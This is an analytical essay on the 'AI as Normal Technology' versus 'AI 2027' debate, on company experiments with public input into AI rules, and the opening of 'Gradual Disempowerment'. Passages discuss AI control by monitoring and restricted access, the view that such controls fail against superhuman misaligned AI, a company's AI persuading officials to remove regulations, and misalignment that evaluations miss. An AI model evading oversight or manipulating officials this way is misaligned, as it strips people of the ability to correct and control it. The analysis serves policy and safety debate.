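Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to its social effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. Companies build it into products, such as a code editor. Early users learn what they can do with the products, for instance by making simple apps of their own. Finally, organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limits, and a better model does little to remove those on the later stages. The examples are from a World Bank talk by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

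"AI as Normal Technology" gives evidence of slow adoption from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most of these systems still relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety was a major reason, because developers find it hard to anticipate how a complex model will fail. A tool for predicting sepsis, for example, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it.

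Learning from the real world is slow too. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't let them crash millions of times to find out what worked. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* interprets this argument to mean that each advance in AI would have to wait until people had widely deployed the previous one. Slow adoption would then hold back AI research as well as AI's effects.

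Narayanan and Kapoor don't use "normal" to mean harmless or predictable. In a September 2025 guide to the essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they mention AI companions as a development whose effects surprised most observers. They also write that a laboratory breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect slow effects even if AI improves rapidly. This makes the view harder to test, because impressive new models don't count against it.

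### Control, and who gets access

Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about superintelligence should focus on power, the ability to change one's environment, rather than on intelligence. They argue that people gain power from their tools. A forecaster with polls and a computer does far better than an ancestor with the same brain, and AI will be another tool for her to use. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

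A more intelligent system doesn't automatically gain power either, because people decide what it can affect. A company can audit a system before using it, monitor it, give it only the access its task requires, and test it on minor work before trusting it with anything important. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

They would also put defences against misuse where the attacks happen. A model that helps write an email often can't determine whether the email is part of a scam, but an email provider can filter out suspicious messages regardless of who or what wrote them.

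Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about power concerns nonproliferation, which means keeping the most capable AI in few hands. Governments might do this by licensing developers or banning companies from releasing a model's weights, the learned numbers that let other people run it. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such rules increase market concentration and make everyone's safety depend on a single barrier. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four kinds of measure: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills needed for defence, steps that help however AI develops, and steps that assume people stay in control.

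Narayanan and Kapoor develop the case against restrictions in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously costly, but governments could at least partly enforce it because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that openly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A government determined to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would therefore have to keep extending its powers, perhaps until it approved every new model and controlled what researchers could publish.

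Whether restrictions concentrate power depends on their design. If only three companies can afford a licence, the licence protects those companies from competition. A testing requirement that applies only to the largest developers could instead help their smaller competitors. Making AI widely available doesn't guarantee that power is widely shared. A small charity and a large company might run the same free model, but the company could run a million copies of it.

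Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that encouraging open models would help prevent concentration of power if AI is a normal technology, but could release something uncontrollable if it isn't. Their policy advice therefore depends heavily on their forecast.

### The case for preparing now

Scott Alexander wrote the main reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team. He and his colleagues think that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users of AI, and that the least cautious will determine how fast it spreads. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without involving their hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor responded with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys probably counted different activities,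 so neither figure settles how much doctors rely on AI.

The reply's better argument is that how quickly most people adopt AI may not matter, because the *AI 2027* scenario requires rapid adoption by only three groups: AI companies, government officials and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated and very good at using their own products. While a hospital was still deciding whether to buy a model, the company that made it could be using it to develop the next one. Once the company had a superintelligent system, it could use that system to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to remove regulations.

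A standard formula for bottlenecks helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose AI does a share *p* of research work *s* times as fast as people, while the rest continues at the old speed. If the tasks have to follow one another, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *s* = 100, the results are as follows.

| Share of research that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up |
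|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Most of the acceleration comes at the end, when AI takes over the last few tasks. *AI 2027* can therefore predict that progress will be continuous and still become extremely fast. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI can take over all the work, because some of it consists of trying systems out in the world. If these trials make up a fifth of the work and can't be sped up, the work as a whole can never go more than five times faster.

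Alexander and his colleagues answer that future AI may need much less experience. A teenager learns to drive in a few months, and they see no reason for AI always to need more practice than that. If they are right, the slow fifth could shrink to a hundredth. Their reply is convincing for driving, where a learner can practise a whole trip in an hour, but less so for drug trials or economic policy, because a patient's response to a drug may take years to appear however clever the researcher is.

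The AI 2027 authors accept that auditing and monitoring would help while AI is roughly as capable as people, and could buy time to find something better. But they expect these controls to fail against AI that is far more capable. They compare the problem with espionage, where an intelligence agency with excellent computer security still has to worry about whether its employees are loyal. Resilience has the same weakness if the AI that defenders rely on for protection is itself misaligned.

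The reply also disputes the idea that policymakers can wait. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, because the true risk might be zero and research could eventually show whether it is. They also reject multiplying the harm of a catastrophe by its estimated probability, since experts' estimates can differ by orders of magnitude. Alexander and his colleagues point to early 2020, when some people treated a COVID-19 pandemic as too speculative to plan for. They argue that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as if it were safe, and that preparation would still make sense if the danger were 50 years away.

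Narayanan and Kapoor didn't respond point by point because they thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. They said they had written little about AI improving itself because they don't expect it to remove the external limits on building and using powerful systems. But they conceded in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve self-improvement.

Alexander and his colleagues deny that they want to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. They prefer regulating the companies or an agreement between countries to slow down together, and argue that this would reduce both concentration of power and the risk from misaligned AI. They also note that Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis. This is a serious omission in an argument about power, because military AI could end a government's dependence on willing soldiers.

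### The joint statement

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the *AI 2027* team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement, which Narayanan, Kapoor, Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland rewrote until it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk Magazine on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

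They define "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people. Lazar and Pascal set a much lower bar, the median person. The eleven points of agreement cover forecasts and policy.

| Subject | What they agreed | What they left open or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| AI before strong AGI | It is a normal technology and will spread fairly gradually | How long this period will last |
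| Strong AGI within a decade | The results would not be normal at all | Whether it is likely |
| Benchmarks (standard tests of AI) | AI could match or beat experts on most existing ones by 2027 or 2028 | How much high scores reveal about real work |
| The world in early 2029 | It will probably look much as it did in 2025, and AI may still fail at simple tasks such as booking a flight | When such failures will end |
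| Long-run importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether AI will soon matter more than any earlier technology |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every system as possibly misaligned | Whether other controls could contain superhuman AI |
| Critical systems | Current AI must not control them | Whether people could safely hand over some decisions later |
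| Policy | Transparency, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more government expertise, wider use of AI, and no secret acceleration of AI research | Whether to restrict who may build or release advanced AI |

The first two agreements are weaker than they sound. *AI 2027* can accept that AI is normal before strong AGI while expecting that period to be short. But the second agreement does commit Narayanan and Kapoor to accepting that their view will have failed or will no longer be useful if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade.

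The statement also records that Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen had moved their forecasts later. In April 2025 their median dates for strong AGI were 2028, 2031 and 2031, respectively. By November they were 2030, 2035 and 2033. The three attribute the change to events and to improvements in their forecasting model, so there is no reason to think Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments caused it.

The eleven points of agreement don't include concentration of power, although it was the essay's main connection with democratic freedoms. The point about secrecy comes closest, since secret progress would prevent outsiders from overseeing whoever was responsible for it. But a company could satisfy that point by publishing everything while still controlling most of the world's AI.

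### How to settle the factual disputes

Settling the dispute about adoption requires measuring what people delegate to AI, not just how many people use it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, the journalist Derek Thompson reviewed the economic evidence in 2026 and found average growth, unemployment below 5 percent, and rising employment and wages in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. This counts against predictions of immediate mass unemployment, but it does little to decide between the two groups, because the *AI 2027* authors also expect a fairly normal economy until shortly before strong AGI.

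The most important factual question is whether automated research can advance AI faster than the rest of the economy adopts it. The best evidence would be the time between comparable advances as AI takes over nearly all of the work inside a company. *AI 2027* is right on this question if those intervals shrink sharply while adoption elsewhere stays slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right if trials outside the laboratory keep the intervals long.

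The joint statement contained a related prediction that AI wouldn't be able to work autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, in an *AI as Normal Technology* post with three colleagues, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledged "mounting evidence" that agents could work for very long periods on certain kinds of tasks with little or no human help. This evidence counts against both groups' prediction, but it is more awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slower change.

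Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92 prompted the post. Kapoor, Narayanan and their co-authors pointed out that the prompt was thousands of lines long, that simple operating systems are common student projects, and that Google had not checked whether the agents copied existing code. The project is therefore some evidence of the agents' persistence, but not of their ability to find new ideas, which automated research would also require.

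Researchers could test the predicted limit on AI forecasting by having AI systems compete with well-equipped teams of human forecasters to predict future events. The predicted limit on persuasion is harder to test, because an experiment that got people to act against their own interests would be unethical if the stakes were high.

Evidence on control will come from whether monitoring and restricted access continue to stop misbehaviour as systems become more capable. The joint statement gives some reason to doubt that they will, because Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in it that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The audits they recommend depend on evaluations, so monitoring and restricted access would have to stop more of the misbehaviour. That is harder to reconcile with their remark, two months earlier, that control doesn't seem difficult.

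The risk of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more when a capability becomes freely available. Kapoor and Narayanan cite software that finds security flaws far faster than people can. It was free for years, and defenders adopted it as a standard tool. They admit that the early internet is a less reassuring example, since teenagers brought down major websites before defences improved. They also expect AI-assisted attacks to pose a real risk to schools, hospitals and power grids. These cases show that defenders can catch up, but a society might find it harder to recover from an engineered virus than from malware.

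### Disagreements about values

Better data would not settle the whole disagreement, because part of it is about legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government may pay for defences against superintelligence but may not use a disputed forecast to justify stopping a company from releasing a model. This argument could hold even if the forecast later came true.

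Alexander and his colleagues reply that Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent harm from biased AI systems, even though rules against those systems may also rest on controversial beliefs. This shows that the principle needs more detail, but not that it is wrong. Political philosophers have argued about similar principles for decades. John Rawls thought that public justifications could rely on scientific conclusions only when these were not controversial. By that standard, a forecast of superintelligence would not justify a ban today, but a forecast that AI will erode social trust might not justify one either. Paying for resilience isn't neutral, because the government taxes people who may reject its reasons for spending the money.

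In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan define more carefully the "extraordinary" interventions they object to. An intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it comes before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The more of these features it has, the stronger its justification must be. The last feature is useful because it separates how strict a rule is from how officials adopt it. Strict limits on AI that a legislature debated and passed would have a better claim to legitimacy than the same limits in an emergency order.

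*AI 2027* puts more weight on what people owe their children, and would accept more precaution to avoid an irreversible loss. A person could agree with all of its forecasts and still think that some emergency powers are too dangerous to create, or share Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasts but want strict limits because even a small chance of catastrophe seems unacceptable.

### Who joined in, and what changed

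No democratic theorist co-wrote the original essay, the *AI 2027* team's reply or the joint statement. Both sides mostly treat the choice between resilience and restriction as a question for policymakers, and a theorist could have asked who should decide. Lazar and Pascal had argued that the public should choose whether anyone builds AGI at all, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor look for ways to shape AI after companies have developed it. A reviewer for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend one another's work, thought the essay's title could become a catchphrase like "surveillance capitalism". By May 2026 Kapoor had a fellowship at Princeton's Center for Human Values, which gave him regular access to political philosophers.

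Narayanan and Kapoor changed the direction of their research after the essay's success. They had written mainly about the present effects of AI, in a newsletter called *AI Snake Oil*. They renamed the newsletter, turned to the medium-term future and began a book. They also planned to turn their leaderboard for AI agents into an early-warning system for capabilities that could transform particular fields. They say the response to the essay persuaded them to change direction, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone, though the size of the audience mattered rather than any one objection. The joint statement commits both groups to developing measures that could distinguish between the futures they predict, and completing those measures would be a real collaboration on method.

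Their policy advice changed less. In 2025 they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation. A year later they still opposed it as a main strategy, but said that restricting access to advanced systems "might be helpful in the short run". They also thought voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. They made this modest concession in an essay responding to Thompson, not to the *AI 2027* authors.

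The *AI 2027* team already supported transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting when it wrote its reply, so the joint statement added little to its advice. In the same May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on policies both sides supported, such as audits and legal protection for safety research. They blame the federal government, which they say finds it easier to act against a few companies than to coordinate defences across hospitals, schools and agencies. If they are right, this is also an objection to their own strategy of resilience, which requires that kind of coordination.

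## Experiments with public input at AI companies, and political scientists' objections

Anthropic and Google DeepMind tested ways to ask the public how AI should behave. Two of their experiments, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI and DeepMind's STELA, had already come up at the Stanford workshop. In a third, DeepMind built a system that drafts statements for divided groups to agree on. Reports of all three appeared in 2024. Each experiment drew on democratic theory, but some political scientists think the researchers drew on the wrong part of it.

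### A chatbot trained on the public's rules

Anthropic uses a method called Constitutional AI, in which a language model judges possible answers against a list of principles, and the company trains its chatbot on those judgements. Anthropic's researchers had written the principles, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation, tried using principles from the public instead.

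In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues recruited 1,002 adults who resembled the American population in age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements by choosing agree, disagree or pass. Most had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

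The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. They cut "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a written principle can't give a chatbot the means to report anything. This was sensible technically, but it meant the public could only decide questions that Anthropic's training method could handle.

Huang and colleagues chose among the remaining statements using a score called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the voters by opinion into two groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off score at 0.723.

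Suppose 95 percent of the larger group and 60 percent of the smaller one agree with a statement. About 83 percent of all voters support it, but its score is only 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57, which is too low for it to enter the constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore not quite right to describe the process as "a kind of rule by the majority". But the score protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5 percent of the voters in each group have a disability and object to a rule that everyone else likes, the rule scores 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and goes into the constitution.

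The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same.

| Measure | Public's rules | Anthropic's rules |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |
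| Social bias, nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

The last two rows matter most to a safety researcher. Huang and colleagues' abstract describes the models as equivalent in harmlessness, although they report that the difference was barely statistically significant. (They label this score "harmfulness" in their table but discuss it as harmlessness.) On the usual scale for such ratings, a 22-point gap means people would prefer the model with Anthropic's rules about 53% of the time. The public's rules may therefore have made the model slightly less safe as well as fairer.

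The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. When someone asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model trained on the public's version explained why it wasn't, while the other declined to answer. On political questions, the public's model more often refused to give an opinion, so its answers matched those of every American political group slightly less well than the other model's did. The public had asked for an impartial chatbot, and meeting that request lowered the match, so it would be a mistake to judge how democratic a model is by comparing its opinions with a poll.

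Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, where much of the disagreement between people would show up. The model they trained was for research, and the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in 2026 is a separate document.

### Rules from focus groups

DeepMind's STELA project (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) focused on people whom technology companies often treat as unusual cases. It recruited 44 Americans from four historically marginalised groups: 12 women, 12 Southeast Asian Americans, 11 African Americans and 9 Latino participants. The project produced a set of rules in four steps.

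1. Experts on online abuse listed themes that concerned each group. The researchers had one chatbot provoke another on those themes, a form of automated red-teaming, and selected six to ten ambiguous exchanges for each session.
2. Participants rated how appropriate the chatbot's answers were, discussed them by video for 90 minutes with a moderator, and rated them again. Eight groups met between December 2022 and March 2023.
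3. Two of the researchers turned the participants' comments into rules. For example, someone said an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", which became a rule against being rude or judgemental. After merging similar rules they had 38.
4. Outside experts checked whether the rules reflected what participants had said.

In one exchange, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asked about a scholarship for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot said the engineer would probably qualify, then took this back on the grounds that, after five years of work, the engineer was no longer "underprivileged". A participant wanted the chatbot to admit it couldn't tell and to suggest someone who could. Voting on general statements such as "be honest" would probably not produce such specific advice.

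Bergman and colleagues compared their STELA rules with those that developers had written for Anthropic's Claude, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. They classed 21 percent of the STELA rules under impartiality, compared with 4 percent of Sparrow's and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. Only 11 percent of the STELA rules concerned harmlessness, compared with 31 to 73 percent of each developer's rules.

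The difference in harmlessness is hard to interpret because the researchers chose what participants saw. They left out very toxic answers to avoid upsetting people, and asked about offensive speech rather than topics such as instructions for making weapons. Participants who never saw a dangerous answer had little reason to propose a rule against one. The finding about impartiality is more persuasive because the Anthropic experiment produced a similar result with a different method and a nationwide sample.

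Bergman and colleagues didn't report training a model on the rules, and said it remained to be seen whether such rules would reduce harm better than a developer's. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) cites their project, STELA, as an earlier example of its community-centred approach to evaluating healthcare chatbots. This approach involves community members in collecting data and combines their perspectives with those of specialists.

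### An AI mediator

DeepMind's other experiment was much larger, with 5,734 participants. A team led by Michael Henry Tessler built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants discussed British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, in groups of up to five. The team reported the results in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), published in *Science*.

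Each participant wrote a short opinion. One language model then drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. The system treated the predicted rankings as votes to select the top drafts. The participants ranked those drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, which the system used to write new drafts for another vote. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

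Participants preferred the AI's statements to those written by people acting as mediators, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The advantage was modest, with more than 56 percent preferring the AI's statement, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). The AI took seconds, while people needed several minutes. Tessler and his co-authors also found that groups were less divided after using the AI mediator, but not after only reading one another's opinions.

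How the system combines rankings can determine what counts as common ground. Suppose three members of a group want to lower the voting age and two don't, and they would give three statements the following scores out of 10.

| Statement | Each of three supporters | Each of two opponents | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the voting age to 16 | 9 | 1 | 29 | 1 |
| Try it in local elections first | 7 | 6 | 33 | 6 |
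| Keep the voting age at 18 | 1 | 9 | 21 | 1 |

The compromise has the highest total score and the highest minimum score. But the mediator used a ranking method, the Schulze method, which always chooses an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote. Lowering the age wins both of its contests by three votes to two, so the method would choose the majority's statement. An earlier version of the mediator used scores. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) defend rankings, arguing that it is hard to compare how strongly different people feel and that scores reward exaggeration. If the three supporters of lowering the age claimed to value the compromise at 1, its total would fall to 15 and lowering the age would win.

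In practice, the mediator's first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, and after the criticisms it gave minorities more weight than their share of the group. This is reassuring about groups of five, but not necessarily about larger ones. Tessler and colleagues imagine 1,000 residents divided among 100 tables of ten, with the AI finding common ground at each table and then among groups of tables. A view held by two people at every table would have 200 supporters, but it could be left out of every table's statement and never reach the next round.

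They recognise that an AI's summary of 1,000 opinions is also hard to check, since the AI might have invented some of them. They treat this as a case of scalable oversight, the safety problem of supervising a system whose work people can't easily evaluate. Their suggested solutions include AI critics and splitting the task into parts small enough for people to check. This is one of the better examples of a method from safety research helping with a problem about democracy, although they haven't yet tested it on large deliberations.

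### What the experiments borrowed

All three experiments responded to what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. It is hard to include everyone, give everyone an equal voice and have people think carefully together, all at once. An election does the first two well, while a citizens' assembly includes fewer people so that they can have an equal voice and discuss issues carefully.

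| | Collective Constitutional AI | STELA | DeepMind's mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main idea borrowed | Representative sampling, with votes to find consensus | Deliberation | Consensus through deliberation |
| Did participants talk to one another? | No | Yes | No, they communicated through the AI |
| Who wrote the final text? | Researchers, closely following public statements | Researchers, from the discussion | The AI, from opinions and criticisms |

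None of the experiments borrowed a complete theory. Huang and colleagues say that letting participants deliberate could have produced a more reflective public voice. Bergman and colleagues write that their process was neither "fully deliberative", because participants didn't have to reach a consensus, nor "fully participatory". The mediator gives people no new information, as a sample information sheet in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) shows, so a group could agree on something false. Tessler and colleagues suggest adding an AI expert but worry that it could steer the group towards a particular answer.

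Some critics object to aiming for consensus at all. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* summarises an argument by Volpe that the Habermas Machine is based on a misunderstanding of Habermas. On Volpe's reading, Habermas didn't think people should structure a discussion to end in agreement, and an AI that optimises for agreement could interfere with their freedom to reason together. Other critics say that such technical solutions take the politics out of political questions.

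Tessler and colleagues have a partial answer. They write that common ground can include an accurate account of a disagreement, such as "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", which people could then settle by voting. Someone who thinks politics is mostly about conflict would find that much more satisfying than a bland statement of shared values. But the statements in the experiment mostly started from the group's shared beliefs, and the system selected them for participants' approval. A mediator meant to describe disagreements well would need a different test, perhaps whether each side recognised its own position.

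### The case for organised publics

In the most thorough objection, *AI and Democratic Publics* (2025), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han argue that research on AI and democracy concentrates far too much on deliberation and sortition, the selection of citizens by lottery. Both ideas treat citizens as individuals who put their interests aside, reason together for a short time and go home. Farrell and Han see this as democracy without politics, because it leaves out the parties, unions, churches and movements through which people compete for power.

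Following the philosopher John Dewey, they define a public as a continuing relationship between people who share a problem and act together on it. People in a public change one another's views and learn to negotiate. They also expect to meet again, so the losers of a dispute have a reason to accept the result, since they may win next time. Members of a panel that meets only once don't have that prospect.

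Farrell and Han's best example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes Muslim centres, churches, childcare providers, rural organisers and Black barbershops. When the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, many of the coalition's progressive Christians were furious, while much of its Muslim and rural membership supported the decision. The coalition could easily have split, but it survived because its leaders had spent years meeting and working out how their interests fitted together. In 2023 it helped pass a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state senate. A mediator would probably have found little common ground on abortion, but the members stayed together because they needed one another for other things.

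By this standard, the company experiments appear to fall far short. In STELA, participants identified themselves by two letters to protect their privacy, so they would have struggled to find one another afterwards. Participants in the mediator experiment never spoke directly. These were good research practices, but they prevented participants from forming a lasting group that could return a year later to ask what the company had done.

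Farrell and Han and Tessler and colleagues at DeepMind draw nearly opposite lessons from the same case. In *Voices in the Code*, David Robinson describes how American doctors, patients and donor families argued over a formula for allocating kidneys. Tessler and colleagues write that the result was widely praised and that its "only serious limitation" was taking 20 years. Farrell and Han, who say it took a decade, credit the long argument with turning people with conflicting interests into a community that could live with a compromise.

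Both could be partly right. Every year of delay left patients under a worse system, and an AI that quickly found options most people could accept might have saved some time. But patients and donor families also had to gain a place in a discussion that experts had dominated, and a better summary of opinions would not have given them one. A useful experiment would compare groups that reached a decision quickly with an AI to groups that reached the same decision slowly through negotiation, then test which groups still accepted it after it had gone against some of their members.

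Farrell and Han's argument also has weaknesses. They describe two successes but don't compare them with similar organisations that failed. They acknowledge that organised groups can damage democracy, as some did in Weimar Germany, and that they exaggerated the contrast between the two approaches for clarity. A more serious problem is that some people can organise much more easily than others. Kidney patients know they are affected and have an urgent reason to act, while people whom a chatbot slightly misleads may never find out. Random selection gives those people a chance to be heard, and Tessler and colleagues point out that well-resourced groups can dominate ordinary consultations.

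Farrell and Han call the mediator "something genuinely new in the world" and suggest that it could help an organised public find shared aims. For instance, a coalition like ISAIAH could use it to prepare for a difficult meeting while still doing the negotiating itself. That would be a good joint project, and neither side would have to abandon its theory.

### A company can ignore the answer

Farrell and Han's argument is about what kind of public takes part. A separate problem is that the company stays in charge regardless. Participants at the Stanford workshop doubted that a leading developer could run a legitimate process. Valenzuela and Harding also record questions about whether STELA should have included a group such as the white working class, and whether Anthropic's search for consensus would reinforce its model's "liberal bias", a criticism that the company's speaker welcomed. Choices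 like these can affect the result even if everyone behaves honestly.

The company can also disregard the result. None of the three research teams reported that its company had committed to adopting what participants decided. Anthropic's participants were told that their rules would be used to train a chatbot, and they were, but this didn't oblige the company to release the chatbot. DeepMind's team describes the mediator's statements as proposals that people may accept or reject.

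A safety researcher might think the company should keep a veto. One of the example statements in the Anthropic experiment was that the AI should protect free speech even when the content could be harmful, and a binding vote could have forced the company to train on a rule like that. Bergman and colleagues also found tensions between what communities wanted and what experts on law and human rights advised. But a company could give participants some binding power and still keep some safeguards. It could promise in advance to adopt rules that pass a set threshold, let an independent panel block dangerous ones, and publish its reasons whenever it refused a rule. Outsiders could then see how often the company overruled participants.

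Divya Siddarth of the Collective Intelligence Project, a co-author of the Anthropic study, has accepted the main point. In *AI + Democracy*, a talk that the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published in December 2025, she distinguished three purposes of democracy: reconciling different values, gathering information and constraining concentrated power (Siddarth, 2025). She thinks public input is useful for the first two. Her organisation has surveyed people in 70 countries about relationships between humans and AI, for example, and found views too different for any single policy to satisfy. But she said input was "not that helpful for constraints on power", because people have no leverage and "all of these things we did voluntarily".

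This admission is important because it comes from someone who designs these processes and has reason to defend them. In light of it, the Anthropic experiment is good evidence that a company can learn from the public and train a working model on what it learns, but not that the public can stop the company from doing something.

Siddarth proposed two ways to go further. Her organisation works with civil society groups in India to evaluate models, partly because testing in rich countries misses local harms. For example, India restricts ultrasound scans because some parents abort girls, and she said that language models had made these restrictions easier to get around. She also wants personal AI agents that help people choose, negotiate and leave services that treat them badly. The work in India is closer to what Farrell and Han recommend, since it involves organisations that will still exist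 after the evaluation. Personal agents would give each customer more power individually, which might push a company in a competitive market to treat customers better but wouldn't build the loyalty that a movement needs to last.

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, argue instead that democracies should keep language models out of formal decision-making but can use them to strengthen informal public debate, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. One reason, which Lazar later repeated with Cuéllar, is that the losing side must be able to see that a formal procedure was fair. Another is that taking part is valuable in itself, and automation could remove that value even if it predicted everyone's votes correctly.

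This distinction separates the mediator's possible uses quite well. Tessler and colleagues suggest using the mediator to improve fact-checking notes on social media, which Lazar and Manuali could accept. More speculatively, Tessler and colleagues suggest using it to help parties negotiate the wording of laws, which is much closer to a formal decision. But informal debate determines which proposals reach a parliament, so a mediator that summarised the opinions of millions of people could greatly influence legislation even if it were used only in informal debate.

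The argument applies less clearly to Collective Constitutional AI, where people cast real votes and the formula for combining them is public. Huang and colleagues released the anonymised data and their code, so anyone can recalculate the scores. The mediator uses predicted votes to choose its drafts, and a wrong prediction can exclude a statement before anyone sees it. Tessler and colleagues cite Lazar and Manuali on this problem and suggest showing people the predictions so they can correct them. The predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, who would then have to do more work to get the same representation.

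### Whether the criticism changed later designs

There is little sign so far that Farrell and Han's objection has changed an experiment. Their essay appeared in August 2025, after all three experiments. The later DeepMind essay doesn't cite it, although both teams wrote for the same Knight Institute series. The experimenters mostly suggest improving their work with larger samples, better information and more discussion. Farrell and Han would see these changes as refinements of the same model of democracy.

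Siddarth's emphasis on power is a clearer change of direction, but she didn't attribute it to the critics in her talk, and her own experience of voluntary projects is enough to explain it. There is better evidence that Lazar and Manuali influenced a design, because Tessler and colleagues cite them when suggesting that participants be able to correct the AI's predictions, but the idea is still only a proposal.

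Some recent work has moved further from organised politics. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating deliberation to AI representatives, because AI mediators still require people to read, write and return as a discussion develops. In Farrell and Han's view, people learn to compromise and trust one another through this repeated effort, so removing it would also remove much of the reason to deliberate.

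## Workshops on politics after artificial general intelligence, 2025–2026

Siddarth doubted public input because the people who give it have no leverage over the company that asks for it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask how ordinary people got their leverage over companies and governments, and how much they would keep if AI did their work. Four of the paper's six authors later organised a workshop on life after AGI in Vancouver in July 2025. Workshops followed in San Diego that December and in Berkeley in May 2026.

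### The argument of "Gradual Disempowerment"

Kulveit and colleagues describe a catastrophe that could happen without misuse or a sudden takeover by a misaligned system, the two risks AI safety researchers have mostly worried about. It could happen even if every AI system did what its user asked and nobody planned a takeover. They use "alignment" to mean the degree to which a system gives people what they want, and they apply the term to societies as well as AI models.

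1. Economies, states and cultures give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep these systems aligned explicitly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
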